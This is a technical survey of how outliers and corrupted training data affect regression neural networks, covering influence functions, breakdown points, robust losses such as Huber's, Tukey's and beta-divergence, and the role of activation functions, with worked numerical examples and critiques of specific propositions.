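# Robustness of neural networks to outliers and corrupted training data, and the role of the activation function

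## Outliers, influence functions, breakdown points and network training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the formula's outputs come close to a set of examples. In regression, each example pairs an input (such as the readings of twenty sensors in a factory) with a numerical response (such as the temperature of the product), and the trained network predicts the response for new inputs. Such data contain errors, for example when a sensor fails, a clerk drops a decimal point, or someone merges files that use different units. Robust statistics studies how far such errors distort an estimate and how to build estimates that resist them. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces the field to Peter Huber's work of 1964 and Frank Hampel's of 1968.

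A trained network is an estimate computed from data, so the two standard questions of robust statistics apply to it: how far can a few bad examples move it, and what share of bad examples makes it useless? Some researchers argue that a single bad example is enough to make ordinary training fail. Others think the outcome depends on the loss function, which converts prediction errors into a penalty, or on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each node. Still others report that large networks tolerate heavy random corruption without special measures. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what counts as bad data, what counts as failure, and where the bad data enter the training calculations.

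### What counts as bad data

The usual starting point is the contamination model. Let P be the distribution that produces good observations and Q any other distribution whatever. The data then come from the mixture

(1 − r)P + rQ,

where r is the contaminated share. Nothing restricts Q: it may scatter points widely, or pile them all on one spot. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) credits the model to Tukey and Huber and ranks it as the best known and most important of its kind. In a data set of n rows, the corresponding operation is to replace some of the rows with arbitrary ones.

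In regression, it matters which part of a row is wrong, and *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (Werner, 2022) distinguishes three cases. A response outlier has an ordinary input but a response far from what that input implies. An input outlier has extreme input values, whatever its response. In cell-wise contamination, single entries of the data table are corrupted independently, so a row may have one wrong number among twenty right ones.

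Cell-wise contamination spreads quickly across rows. If a table has twenty inputs and one response, and each of the 21 cells in a row is corrupted independently with probability 0.1, the chance that a row stays entirely clean is 0.9²¹, about 11%. A corruption rate of 3.3% per cell is enough to spoil about half the rows. Methods that find and discount bad rows then have too few good rows to rely on, and *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* shows that standard estimators that resist bad rows very well perform poorly under cell-wise contamination when there are many columns.

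All of this happens before training. Adversarial attacks, which change the inputs of a trained model to provoke a wrong output, are a different problem and are not covered below.

### Influence functions and breakdown points

The average is the simplest estimate that shows the effect of contamination. In lecture slides, Po-Ling Loh considers good data with mean zero mixed with a fraction r of data from another distribution Q, which gives the mixture a mean of r times the mean of Q. If r is 1% and Q has mean 10,000, the average converges to 100, and collecting more data from the same source does not remove this error.

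Two measures describe this sensitivity, one for a vanishingly small amount of contamination and one for a large amount. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, developed the local measure, which he described as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". A functional here is a rule T that takes a whole distribution F and returns a number, as the mean and the median do. The influence function at a point x is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

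[T((1 − ε)F + ε·(point mass at x)) − T(F)] / ε.

For the mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence function is x − μ, which grows without limit as x does. If x lies above the median m, the new median t must satisfy (1 − ε)F(t) = 1/2, which puts it roughly ε/(2f(m)) higher than before, where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. The influence function is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for every x above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for every x below it. Because it doesn't depend on how far x is from the median, statisticians say that the median has bounded influence.

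The numbers 1 to 9 have a mean and median of 5. Adding a tenth number, x = 10, raises both to 5.5. If x = 1,000 instead, the mean is 104.5 but the median is still 5.5. The sensitivity curve, the finite-sample version of the influence function, is here ten times the change caused by adding x. For the mean it is 10 × ((45 + x)/10 − 5) = x − 5, which grows without bound as x increases. For the median it is 10 × (5.5 − 5) = 5 for any x above 6.

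The global measure is the breakdown point. Hampel defined it in 1971 for distributions, building on an idea of Hodges, and Donoho and Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) gives a definition that uses no probability distribution. For a sample X of n points, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the points with arbitrary values can move the estimate T arbitrarily far.

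For the ten numbers 1 to 10, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/10, because replacing one number can move the mean to any value. If the four smallest numbers are replaced with an enormous value M, the fifth and sixth numbers in order are 9 and 10, so the median is 9.5, which is badly off but finite. If five are replaced, the median becomes (10 + M)/2, which grows with M, so the median's breakdown point is 5/10. This agrees with the general formula for the median in *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007), which is (n + 1)/2 rounded down and divided by n. As samples grow, the breakdown point of the mean tends to 0 and that of the median to 1/2. This limit of 1/2 is also the highest possible for any estimate of a centre that shifts along with the data. Rousseeuw explains that beyond half, it becomes impossible to tell the good part of the sample from the bad.

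The breakdown point is a crude measure of robustness. An estimate can stay finite and still be poor, as the median of 9.5 shows, and Rousseeuw regarded a good breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. Davies and Gather warn that the value can depend on the particular sample. They give an example of eleven measurements, five of them equal to 1.3, in which changing one other value to 1.3 reduces a standard robust measure of spread to zero, although the same measure survives far more contamination in samples without repeats. They also warn that the breakdown point depends on how one measures the distance between two estimates, since two parameter values can be far apart numerically yet describe indistinguishable data. This problem is acute for networks because very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. Some researchers therefore prefer functional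 breakdown, which judges the fitted function's values instead of the weights.

### Leverage in a straight-line fit

Regression adds a difficulty that does not arise for averages. Least squares chooses the intercept and slope that minimise the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the observed response minus the fitted one. For the five points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), it returns the line y = x exactly.

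If we first corrupt a response by changing (3, 3) to (3, 23), the fitted line becomes y = x + 4. The slope doesn't change because the bad point is in the middle of the inputs, and the point's residual of 16 makes it easy to spot.

If we restore that point and instead corrupt an input, recording (5, 5) as (100, 5), least squares gives y = 2.42 + 0.026x, an almost flat line. The bad point's residual is −0.05, the smallest of the five in magnitude. The good points (1, 1) and (4, 4) have residuals of about −1.45 and 1.47, so deleting the points with the largest residuals would remove good data. Rousseeuw saw the same masking in his simulations.

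Leverage is the name for this power of an extreme input. For a straight line, the leverage of point i is

1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average input, and it equals the amount by which the fitted value at that point moves when its response moves by one unit. For the point at 100 it is 0.9995: the line follows that single response almost perfectly. In the clean data the point at 5 had leverage 0.6 and the point at 3 had 0.2.

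The least-squares line is the line for which the residuals rᵢ sum to zero and the products rᵢxᵢ of residual and input also sum to zero. With the correct line y = x, the good points contribute nothing to the sum of products, and the bad one contributes −95 × 100 = −9,500. The line has to rotate until the contributions balance. A point can upset this balance through a large residual, a large input, or both.

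### Loss functions

The oldest remedy is to replace the square with another function. If ρ is the loss applied to a residual r and ψ is its derivative, the balancing condition becomes Σψ(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0, so ψ determines how strongly each residual affects the fit. The resulting estimates are called M-estimators. The table lists the losses that recur in work on neural networks, where abs(r) is the absolute value of r.

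| Loss | ρ(r) | Derivative ψ(r) | Is the loss bounded? | Is the derivative bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | no | no |
| Absolute | abs(r) | the sign of r | no | yes, by 1 |
| Huber | r²/2 while abs(r) ≤ δ, then δ·abs(r) − δ²/2 | r while abs(r) ≤ δ, then δ with the sign of r | no | yes, by δ |
| Tukey's biweight | (k²/6)·[1 − (1 − r²/k²)³] while abs(r) ≤ k, then k²/6 | r(1 − r²/k²)² while abs(r) ≤ k, then 0 | yes, by k²/6 | yes, by about 0.29k |
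| Trimmed squares | r²/2 for the h smallest squared residuals, 0 for the rest | r for the residuals it keeps, 0 for the rest | no fixed bound | no fixed bound |

*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) recounts that Huber introduced his loss in 1964 for estimating a centre and had extended the framework to regression by his 1972 Wald Lectures. The loss treats small residuals as least squares does and caps the influence of large ones. Under Tukey's loss, a point whose residual exceeds a threshold k has exactly zero influence and drops out of the estimating equations. Losses whose influence returns to zero in this way are called redescending. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (Loh, 2015) points out that a redescending loss is never convex. It can have several local minima, so an algorithm's result may depend on its starting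 point.

In trimming, whether a point counts depends on how its residual ranks among the others, not on the size of its residual alone. Werner therefore does not class trimming as a robust loss function. The β-divergence losses, another family, downweight observations that are improbable under the assumed noise.

Fitting the five points, including the response outlier (3, 23), with the absolute loss gives exactly y = x. Huber's loss with δ = 1.5, a customary value, gives y = x + 0.375, and would give the same line if the outlier's response were 23 million.

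With the input outlier (100, 5), the absolute loss gives a slope of 0.03. Huber's loss gives exactly the least-squares line, because every residual from that line is smaller than 1.5 and the cap never applies. Trimming the largest residual recovers y = x, as does Tukey's loss with k = 1. With k = 4.685, however, Tukey's loss is lower for the flat line than for y = x, because the losses on the flat line's moderate residuals add up to only about 59% of the fixed penalty for rejecting one point outright. This conventional value of k assumes noise of unit size, and these points have no noise. In practice, statisticians first estimate the scale of the noise and divide the residuals by it.

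Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that an M-estimator of the centre of a set of numbers has a breakdown point of 1/2 if ρ is symmetric and ψ is monotone and bounded. In regression, the same losses break down at a vanishing fraction of bad data, because ψ is multiplied by the input, which can be extreme. Rousseeuw gives a large-sample breakdown point of zero for both the absolute and the Huber loss, the same as for least squares.

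The next attempt also downweighted extreme inputs. The Mallows estimator, in Loh's presentation, multiplies each term by a weight such as min{1, b/‖Bx‖}, where b is a constant and B is a matrix that sets the scale of the inputs, so the weighted input cannot exceed a fixed length. This bounds the influence function but does not guarantee a high breakdown point. For such estimators in use in 1984, the breakdown point was at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. That is one third for a straight line and under 5% for twenty coefficients.

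Rousseeuw tested the difference on simulated data. He drew 30 good points around the line y = x + 2, with inputs between 1 and 4, and added a cluster of 20 bad points around (7, 2), so that 40% of the data was contaminated. He chose that figure to exceed the one-third limit. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62. Huber's estimator and two estimators that downweight extreme inputs gave almost the same line as least squares. His own proposal, which minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. It has a breakdown point close to 50%, and so does the trimmed version when it keeps just over half the points. Both fit the majority of the data and ignore the rest, which makes them hard to compute.

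### The network as a regression model

A feed-forward network replaces the straight line with a more flexible function. With one hidden layer of L nodes it computes

f(x; θ) = b + v₁σ(w₁·x + c₁) + … + v_Lσ(w_L·x + c_L).

Each node forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through the activation function σ. The output is a weighted sum of the nodes' results. θ stands for all the adjustable parameters, namely the weights v and w and the constants (biases) b and c. Deeper networks feed the results of one layer into the next. If σ were the identity function, f would be an ordinary linear model. The number of parameters grows quickly. One of the smaller networks in Werner's simulations, with five inputs and two hidden layers of ten nodes, has 181 parameters and is trained on 150 examples.

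No formula gives the best θ, so the computer searches for it by gradient descent. It starts from random values. At each step it computes the predictions, forms the residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ), works out how the average loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. The usual variant uses a random subset of m examples at each step. By the chain rule, the step is

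θ ← θ + (η/m) Σ ψ(rᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where η is the step size and ∇f(xᵢ; θ), the parameter gradient, is the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters at that input.

One observation thus contributes a product:

**(derivative of the loss at the residual) × (parameter gradient at the input).**

In a linear model, the parameter gradient is the input x, together with a 1 for the intercept, and its product with ψ(r) is the ψ(r)x from the line fit. When estimating the centre of a set of numbers, the gradient is 1, so capping ψ is enough. In a network, the parameter gradient is a more complicated function of the input and depends on the activation function.

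The same product governs the influence function. Suppose training has reached a point where the contributions average to zero, add an infinitesimal share of data at (x, y), and differentiate the balancing condition. The estimate moves by

M⁻¹ ψ(y − f(x; θ)) ∇f(x; θ),

where M is a matrix that depends on the good data and not on the added point. For the mean, M is 1 and the expression reduces to x − μ. For the median, M is 2f(m), with f here the density of the data, and the bounded influence found earlier comes out again. Networks strain the formula, because redundant nodes can leave M without an inverse. The bad point nevertheless enters only through the product, and influence is bounded when the product is.

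### Activation functions and the parameter gradient

Four activation functions cover most of the literature on this question.

| Activation | σ(a) | Range | Derivative σ′(a) | Is the output bounded? | Is the derivative bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) | 0 to 1 | σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) | yes | yes, by 1/4 |
| tanh | (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ)/(eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) | −1 to 1 | 1 − tanh²(a) | yes | yes, by 1 |
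| ReLU | max(a, 0) | 0 upwards | 0 for a < 0, 1 for a > 0 | no | yes, by 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᵃ) | above 0 | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) | no | yes, by 1 |

The logistic function, tanh, ReLU and softplus (a smooth approximation to ReLU) all have bounded derivatives. The logistic function and tanh also have bounded outputs, and their derivatives decay exponentially as the input moves away from zero in either direction. The outputs of ReLU and softplus grow without bound as the input increases, and their derivatives stay at or near 1 for large positive inputs.

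For a network with one hidden layer, the entries of the parameter gradient are 1 for b, σ(a) for each output weight v, vσ′(a) for each c, and vσ′(a)xⱼ for the weight on input j, where a is the node's weighted sum. Consider a single node with one input, w = 1, c = 0, v = 1 and b = 0. At the extreme input x = 100, the four entries are 1, 1, practically 0 and practically 0 with tanh, and 1, 100, 1 and 100 with ReLU. At x = −100, they are 1, −1, 0 and 0 with tanh, and 1, 0, 0 and 0 with ReLU, because the ReLU node is inactive. An unbounded activation therefore gives leverage only to extreme inputs that land on its rising side. Which inputs those are depends on the current weights, which change during training. According to Werner, this is why input outliers are so much harder to analyse in networks than response outliers.

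Bounded activations can also fail to bound the entry vσ′(a)xⱼ, because it contains the raw input xⱼ and only the decay of σ′(a) limits its growth. If the node's weights are zero, or if the input grows in a direction that leaves the weighted sum a unchanged, σ′(a) stays constant and the entry grows in proportion to xⱼ. For tanh with one input, the largest value of σ′(wx)x over all x is about 0.45/|w|, which is finite for any nonzero w but grows without limit as w approaches zero.

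Whether the product is bounded depends on both the loss derivative and the parameter gradient. If a tanh network is trained with the squared loss on an example with an ordinary input and a response of a million, the parameter gradient is modest, but the loss derivative is about a million, so the product is very large. Huber's loss would cap that derivative at δ, and Tukey's would set it to zero. If a ReLU network is trained with Huber's loss on an example with an input of a million on the rising side of a node, the loss derivative is at most δ, but the parameter gradient is of the order of a million. Tukey's loss removes the influence of this second example if its residual exceeds k. If the response is close to the network's prediction, however, the loss derivative need not be zero, and the extreme input keeps its leverage.

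## The case that ordinary training fails after a single outlier

Werner (preprint 2022, journal version 2024) argues that one bad response can push the weights of an ordinary regression network arbitrarily far, and that neither Huber's loss nor gradient clipping prevents this. His argument is sound for the squared loss, but the proof has a gap for losses with a bounded derivative, such as Huber's. For those losses, whether one outlier can do this depends on the inputs, the size of the network and any penalty on large weights.

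### Breakdown over the whole course of training

The classical breakdown point concerns a finished estimate. A network's weights come from an iterative search that may never settle, so Werner follows them through training. Let θₖ(Z) stand for all the weights and biases after epoch k of training on data set Z, where an epoch is one round of updates. As in the classical definition, the breakdown point is the smallest m/n for which

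sup over Z′ and over k of ‖θₖ(Z′)‖ = ∞,

where Z′ ranges over all data sets with m examples replaced, and k over all whole numbers.

There is no upper limit on k because Werner excludes early stopping, the practice of halting training before it converges. Suppose a network has only an output bias b, which starts at 0, and is trained on ten responses, the numbers 1 to 9 and an outlier of a million. The squared loss draws b towards their mean of 100,004.5. If a safeguard limits each step to 0.1, b is 100 after 1,000 steps, and it would also be 100 if the outlier were a billion. Always halting after 1,000 steps would therefore make breakdown impossible, although b is already far from every good response and still moving away. Werner adds that any algorithm would look robust in this way if it were stopped right after initialisation.

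The definition misses one kind of failure, as he acknowledges. Many practitioners rescale the responses to lie between 0 and 1 before training. No response can then be arbitrarily large, so response outliers cannot cause breakdown in the formal sense. In the example, however, rescaling squeezes the nine good responses into the interval from 0 to 0.000008, which makes the differences between them almost zero.

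### One response outlier under the squared loss

Werner claims in Proposition 3.1 of his preprint that a single response outlier is enough to cause breakdown, so the breakdown point is 1/n. He assumes that the network's output can grow without limit, as it can when the last layer is a plain weighted sum, and that the loss grows without limit as the residual does. He also assumes that the derivative of the loss does not return to zero for large residuals, and that training averages the gradients of the examples without trimming any. None of these conditions involves the hidden layers' activation function.

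With squared loss, a single outlier can move a network's parameters arbitrarily far in the first training step. Suppose 100 examples have responses and predictions near zero, the step size is 0.1, and one response is changed to a million. The outlier moves the output bias by 0.1 × 1,000,000/100 = 1,000, and it moves the output weight of a logistic node whose output is 0.5 by 500. Doubling the outlier doubles both changes, so no bound on them holds for every data set. A bounded activation cannot prevent this, because the output bias still moves by the same amount.

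Werner addresses two possible ways to avoid this failure. The first is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss, as many practitioners do. The penalty's strength λ is fixed in advance, while the outlier can be arbitrarily large. For a single bias with penalty λb²/2, training settles at the mean of the responses divided by 1 + λ, which still grows in proportion to the outlier. The second is to train on random subsets of the data. Many steps miss the outlier, but the probability of missing it forever is zero.

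Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, give the same figure of 1/n for linear regression with the squared loss and call it well known. This half of the proposition extends that result to networks.

### Averaging only the smallest gradients

Werner's remedy is to compute every example's gradient in each epoch and average only the h gradients with the smallest norms. Proposition 3.2 gives this procedure a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n, the value that Okuno and Yagishita report for the trimmed loss in linear regression.

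With n = 100 and h = 75, the breakdown point is 26/100. Training discards the 25 longest gradients, which removes up to 25 enormous responses, but if there are 26, one stays in the average. For a model that is a single bias, with 74 good responses at zero and a remaining outlier of a million, training settles at 1,000,000/75, or about 13,333, and a larger outlier would move the bias further from zero.

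The proof considers only outliers large enough to trim. Milder bad responses can stay in the average, but if there are at most n − h of them, at least h gradients come from good examples, so none of the h shortest gradients can be longer than the longest good one. This limits each step but not the sum of many steps. Werner describes an attacker who exploits this by changing the data during training. The attacker controls half of the examples, sees the current predictions, and keeps setting each corrupted response slightly above its prediction. If the procedure trims half of the examples, it discards all the good ones, and the output weights grow without limit. An attacker who has to fix the corrupted data before training cannot follow the predictions in this way.

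Trimming by gradient size also depends on outliers having large gradients. Under the absolute loss, every example with a nonzero residual has a gradient of length 1 for a single bias, so ranking the gradients by size cannot identify the outlier.

### Does a bounded pull accumulate?

The second half of the proof of Proposition 3.1 covers gradients bounded by Huber's loss, by clipping or by updates that use only a gradient's sign. If a response goes to infinity, the network's prediction never reaches it, so the outlier has the largest possible effect on the gradient at every step. Werner reasons that this adds a nonzero constant to the output weights in each iteration. Because training has no end, the weights eventually diverge.

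This reasoning includes the outlier's effect on the weights but omits the effect of the other n − 1 examples. The single-bias network illustrates that effect, and it belongs to the class Werner considers because he treats missing connections as weights fixed at zero. Suppose this network is trained with the absolute loss and a step size of 0.1 on ten responses, the numbers 1 to 9 and one arbitrarily large value. Each response above b then adds 0.01 to b at each step, and each response below b subtracts 0.01.

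Starting from 0, all ten responses pull b upwards, and it rises by 0.1 per step. Once b has passed 4, six responses pull up and four pull down, so it rises by only 0.02 per step. Just above 5, five pull each way and b stops. After a million steps the outlier has contributed +10,000, and the other nine together have contributed about −9,995. The resting point is a median of the ten responses, and neither a larger outlier nor longer training changes it. The weights stay bounded over all epochs, so the network does not break down in Werner's own sense. With Huber's loss and δ = 1.5, b settles at 5.5, again whatever the size of the outlier.

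If six of the ten responses were outliers, the net pull would be at least +2 units at every step, and b would go to infinity as the outliers did. The pull on a single bias therefore accumulates only when most of the responses are bad, which agrees with Huber's breakdown point of 1/2 for such estimates of a centre.

The proposition is therefore false as stated for losses with a bounded derivative. Werner himself gives the consideration missing from the proof when he discusses his simulations. Under Huber's loss, he explains, a single outlier contributes too little to the average gradient to control its sign, but a large group of outliers can control it. The journal version still repeats the proposition and its proof without substantive change, though its practical advice differs. The preprint recommends either Huber's loss or a trimmed squared loss, while the journal version recommends Huber's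 loss only where one expects little contamination.

### Gradient clipping and sign-based updates

Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, mainly to keep training numerically stable. It can also defend against outliers, depending on whether it comes before or after averaging.

When a single bias b is trained under the squared loss, each example's gradient is its residual, so clipping these gradients at 1.5 before averaging them is exactly equivalent to using Huber's loss, and b settles at 5.5. This fits Werner's description of clipping as essentially a Huberisation of the loss. In a full network, each example's gradient is the product of the loss derivative and the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, so clipping it also limits how much an extreme input can contribute to one step.

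Clipping the gradient after averaging shortens the step but does not change its direction. With the squared loss and an outlier of a million, b still moves toward 100,004.5 and takes about a million steps of 0.1 to get there. Sign-based updates behave in the same way. In Werner's description of resilient backpropagation, each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the average gradient. Under the squared loss, one large outlier determines that sign until b reaches the mean. Under the absolute loss, the sign depends on how many responses lie on each side of b, so training finds the median. For these methods, Werner's conclusion holds with the squared loss and fails with the absolute loss.

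Random subsets complicate the case of clipping after averaging. A subset that contains a huge outlier moves b up by the maximum step, and a clean subset moves it back by at most the same amount. If fewer than half of the subsets contain outliers, the clean ones can offset these upward steps. With 1,000 examples and subsets of 32, a single outlier appears in 3.2% of the subsets, but 22 outliers affect 51% of them. Training can therefore break down when 2.2% of the examples are outliers, although they would barely shift the median.

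### Absolute-error regression with fixed inputs

In the single-bias network, every response has equal influence on the fit, but fitting a slope as well makes the influence unequal because some inputs have more leverage than others. The closest classical results concern linear regression in which only the responses can be wrong.

He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and Their Breakdown Points*, worked out how many bad responses the absolute loss withstands. Let xᵢ be the inputs of example i, including a 1 for the intercept, and suppose the coefficients move a long distance t in some direction β. The absolute residuals of the good examples then grow in total by about t times the sum of their abs(xᵢ·β), while those of the bad examples shrink by at most t times their own sum. The move can lower the total loss only if the bad examples' sum is at least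 as large as the good examples' sum. Let M be the smallest number of examples whose sum is at least as large as that of all the others in some direction. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-estimators in Linear Models*, proved that the breakdown point is exactly M/n for the absolute loss and between M/n and (M + 1)/n for Huber's loss.

For a straight line with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, M is 2. A single bad response has the most effect at an end, say at input 5, when the line tilts about the point 2. The bad example's sum is then 3 and the others' sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the fit does not break down. If the last input is 100 instead, the bad example's sum is 98 while the others' sum is still 4, and M falls to 1. One response outlier at that input is then enough to break the absolute loss, so Werner's figure of 1/n is correct even though the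 gradient is bounded and no input is wrong.

Inputs without such extremes do better, but they still fall short of the 50% breakdown point of a single bias. With 100 equally spaced inputs, M is 25. The way to break the fit with the fewest corrupted responses is to corrupt the 25 at one end and tilt the line about a point a quarter of the way from the other end. No arrangement of inputs gives a line with an intercept, fitted by absolute error, a breakdown point much above 25%. Mizera and Müller credit this limit to *Leverage and breakdown in L1 regression* (Morgenthaler and Ellis, 1992), which also showed that some arrangements reach it in any number of dimensions. For a line through the origin with equally spaced inputs, He and colleagues calculated a limit of 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. They presented this as a correction to Donoho and Huber, who had put the breakdown point of the absolute loss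 at 1/2 when only the responses are corrupt.

These theorems would apply directly to a network whose hidden layers stayed fixed during training, because its output layer would be a linear regression on the last hidden layer's outputs. Ordinary training also changes the hidden layers, so a response outlier can alter those outputs and increase its own leverage, which cannot happen in linear regression.

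### Networks that can fit every response

Suppose a network has enough parameters to fit all n responses exactly, whatever their values. The minimum of the squared, absolute or Huber loss is then zero, and only a fit that passes through the outlier attains it. Bounded weights give a bounded output at any given input, so as a single outlying response grows without limit, the minimising weights must too. Werner's conclusion therefore holds for the minimum of the loss in such networks, but for a reason that is not in his proof. The network can change its prediction at the outlier while keeping its other predictions fixed, so fitting the outlier does not increase the loss on the other points.

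The linear theory gives the same answer. Mizera and Müller quote an upper limit on the breakdown point of any regression estimate that shifts to match when a linear function is added to the responses. If the inputs have no special alignment, the limit is (n − p + 2)/2, rounded down and divided by n, where n is the number of examples and p is the number of coefficients. With 150 examples and a frozen last hidden layer of ten nodes, p is 11 and the limit is 70/150, or 47%. With 150 coefficients, the limit falls to 1/150.

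Gradient descent may not reach the minimum, because a loss that caps an outlier's pull on the network may need a very long time to fit a distant one. At realistic distances, however, the network can reach the outlier. Okuno and Yagishita found in their experiments that flexible networks may fit outliers even with Huber's or Tukey's loss. Large weights also do not necessarily lead to poor predictions at other inputs.

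Proposition 3.1 includes penalised networks, but a penalty on large weights can change the outcome when gradients are bounded. Take one hidden layer of logistic nodes, Huber's loss, and a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights and biases. The gradient of the loss over all examples with respect to an output weight v is at most δ in absolute value, while the penalty pulls v towards zero with strength λ·abs(v). So abs(v) stays within δ/λ if it starts there, and the same limit applies to the output bias. The loss gradient for a hidden weight is at most δ·abs(v)/4 times the largest input, so the hidden weights stay bounded too. This holds even if every response is an outlier. The protection may be of little practical value, since δ = 1.5 and λ = 0.001 allow output weights of up to 1,500.

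With Huber's loss, the same penalty keeps the logistic network's weights bounded but not the ReLU network's. Suppose 100 examples include an outlier at input 2, and all the other inputs are negative. A ReLU node with a positive input weight w, output weight v and no bias is then active only at the outlier, where it adds 2vw to the output. For a given product vw, the penalty is smallest when v and w are equal, and is then λvw. Raising vw by 1 thus adds 0.001 to the penalty but lowers the average loss by 1.5 × 2/100 = 0.03, until the prediction is within δ of the outlier's target. The minimising weights therefore grow without limit as the target does.

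## The case that a different loss is enough, whatever the activation

Under Huber's loss, a distant outlier keeps a small, constant influence on the fit, and a flexible network can end up fitting it. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, build a training method on a redescending loss, under which that influence shrinks toward zero as the outlier gets more extreme. They claim that the method meets both classical criteria for robustness, with a bounded influence function and a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible. They put few restrictions on the activation function, so the claim covers ReLU. The influence result holds up well for corrupted responses. The breakdown theorem needs an extra condition, because outliers making up 40% of the data can break the fit if they are close together.

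### The β-divergence loss

The method starts from a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let g be the density that generated the data and f the density that the model assigns. For β > 0, the β-divergence between them is

∫ [f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·f^β·g + (1/β)·g^(1+β)].

Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones introduced the β-divergence in 1998 as the density power divergence. As β approaches zero, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. At β = 1, it is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, describe the family as a bridge between maximum likelihood, which is efficient but not robust, and the squared-distance estimate, which is robust but less efficient.

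Nobody knows g, but training does not need it. The last term does not involve the model, so it has no effect on which model is best. The middle term is an average of f^β over data drawn from g, and the average over the sample estimates it. For a network whose noise is normal with standard deviation σ, this gives the loss

L(θ, σ) = (σ√(2π))^(−β) · [1/√(1+β) − ((1+β)/β)·(1/n)·Σ exp(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²))] + 1/β,

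where rᵢ is the residual of example i.

At a fixed σ, minimising this loss means maximising the sum of exponentials. Each example adds 1 to the sum if the network fits it exactly, and close to 0 if the network misses it by many σ. Failing to fit one outlier therefore lowers the sum by at most 1, however far away the outlier lies. When β is very small, each exponential is close to 1 − βrᵢ²/(2σ²), and the method reduces to least squares.

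An example's pull, the derivative of its loss with respect to the prediction, is proportional to s·exp(−βs²/2), where s = r/σ is the residual r in units of the noise scale σ.

| Residual s | Squared loss | Huber's loss, δ = 1.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.07 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻²¹ |

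The pull peaks at s = 1/√β, which is 1.4 for β = 0.5 and 3.2 for β = 0.1. Unlike the pull of Tukey's loss, it never reaches exactly zero, but with β = 0.5 it is negligible at ten standard deviations.

Downweighting also wastes some good data. For estimating the centre of clean normal data, the variance of the estimate is (1+β)³/(1+2β)^(3/2) times that of the mean, which is 1% higher for β = 0.1, 19% for β = 0.5 and 54% for β = 1. Ghosh and Jana therefore advise against β above 1, and suggest choosing β by cross-validation with the largest prediction errors trimmed.

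### Training the weights and the noise scale in turn

The value of σ determines which residuals count as large. If σ is far too big, every residual counts as small and the method behaves like least squares. If it is far too small, good examples lose influence along with the bad ones. Ghosh and Jana therefore estimate σ together with the weights.

Their algorithm begins with random weights and sets σ to 1.4826 times the median distance of the residuals from their median. It then holds σ fixed and trains the weights for 100 epochs on random subsets of 32 examples. Next it holds the weights fixed and searches for the σ that minimises the loss, without letting σ fall below σ₀ (0.001 in their experiments). It alternates these two steps until the loss stops falling.

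For normal noise, the σ that minimises the loss satisfies

σ² = Σ wᵢrᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ − nβ/(1+β)^(3/2)), with wᵢ = exp(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²)).

The paper prints the last term as nβ/(1+β), but setting the derivative of its own loss to zero gives the exponent 3/2.

With β = 0.5, the β-divergence loss removes the outlier's effect on the earlier single-bias network, whose responses are 1 to 9 and a million. If b starts at 0, the initial σ is 3.7. At that scale the outlier's pull on b is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the nine good responses move b to 5. The σ step then gives 3.0, and b stays at 5. The median and Huber's estimate are both 5.5 because they still count the outlier as one response on the high side.

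Ghosh and Jana prove that the loss never rises from one round to the next and converges to a finite value. They also prove that any point where the parameters accumulate is stationary, meaning the loss has zero slope there in the weights and in σ. They assume that each round of weight training lowers the loss by an amount tied to how far the weights moved, and that the σ step is exact. They show that one small gradient step on the full data set meets the first condition, and leave a full analysis of training on random subsets to later work.

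This part of the proof is less secure for ReLU networks than for smooth ones. It requires the loss to lie below some parabola that touches it at the current weights, which is impossible at a kink where the slope jumps upwards. For example, if a ReLU node has input 1 and output weight 1, and the response is −1, the loss is flat while the node's input weight w is negative and climbs once w passes zero. Near such a kink, the step size that the proof needs can shrink towards zero, and the argument for stationarity then fails.

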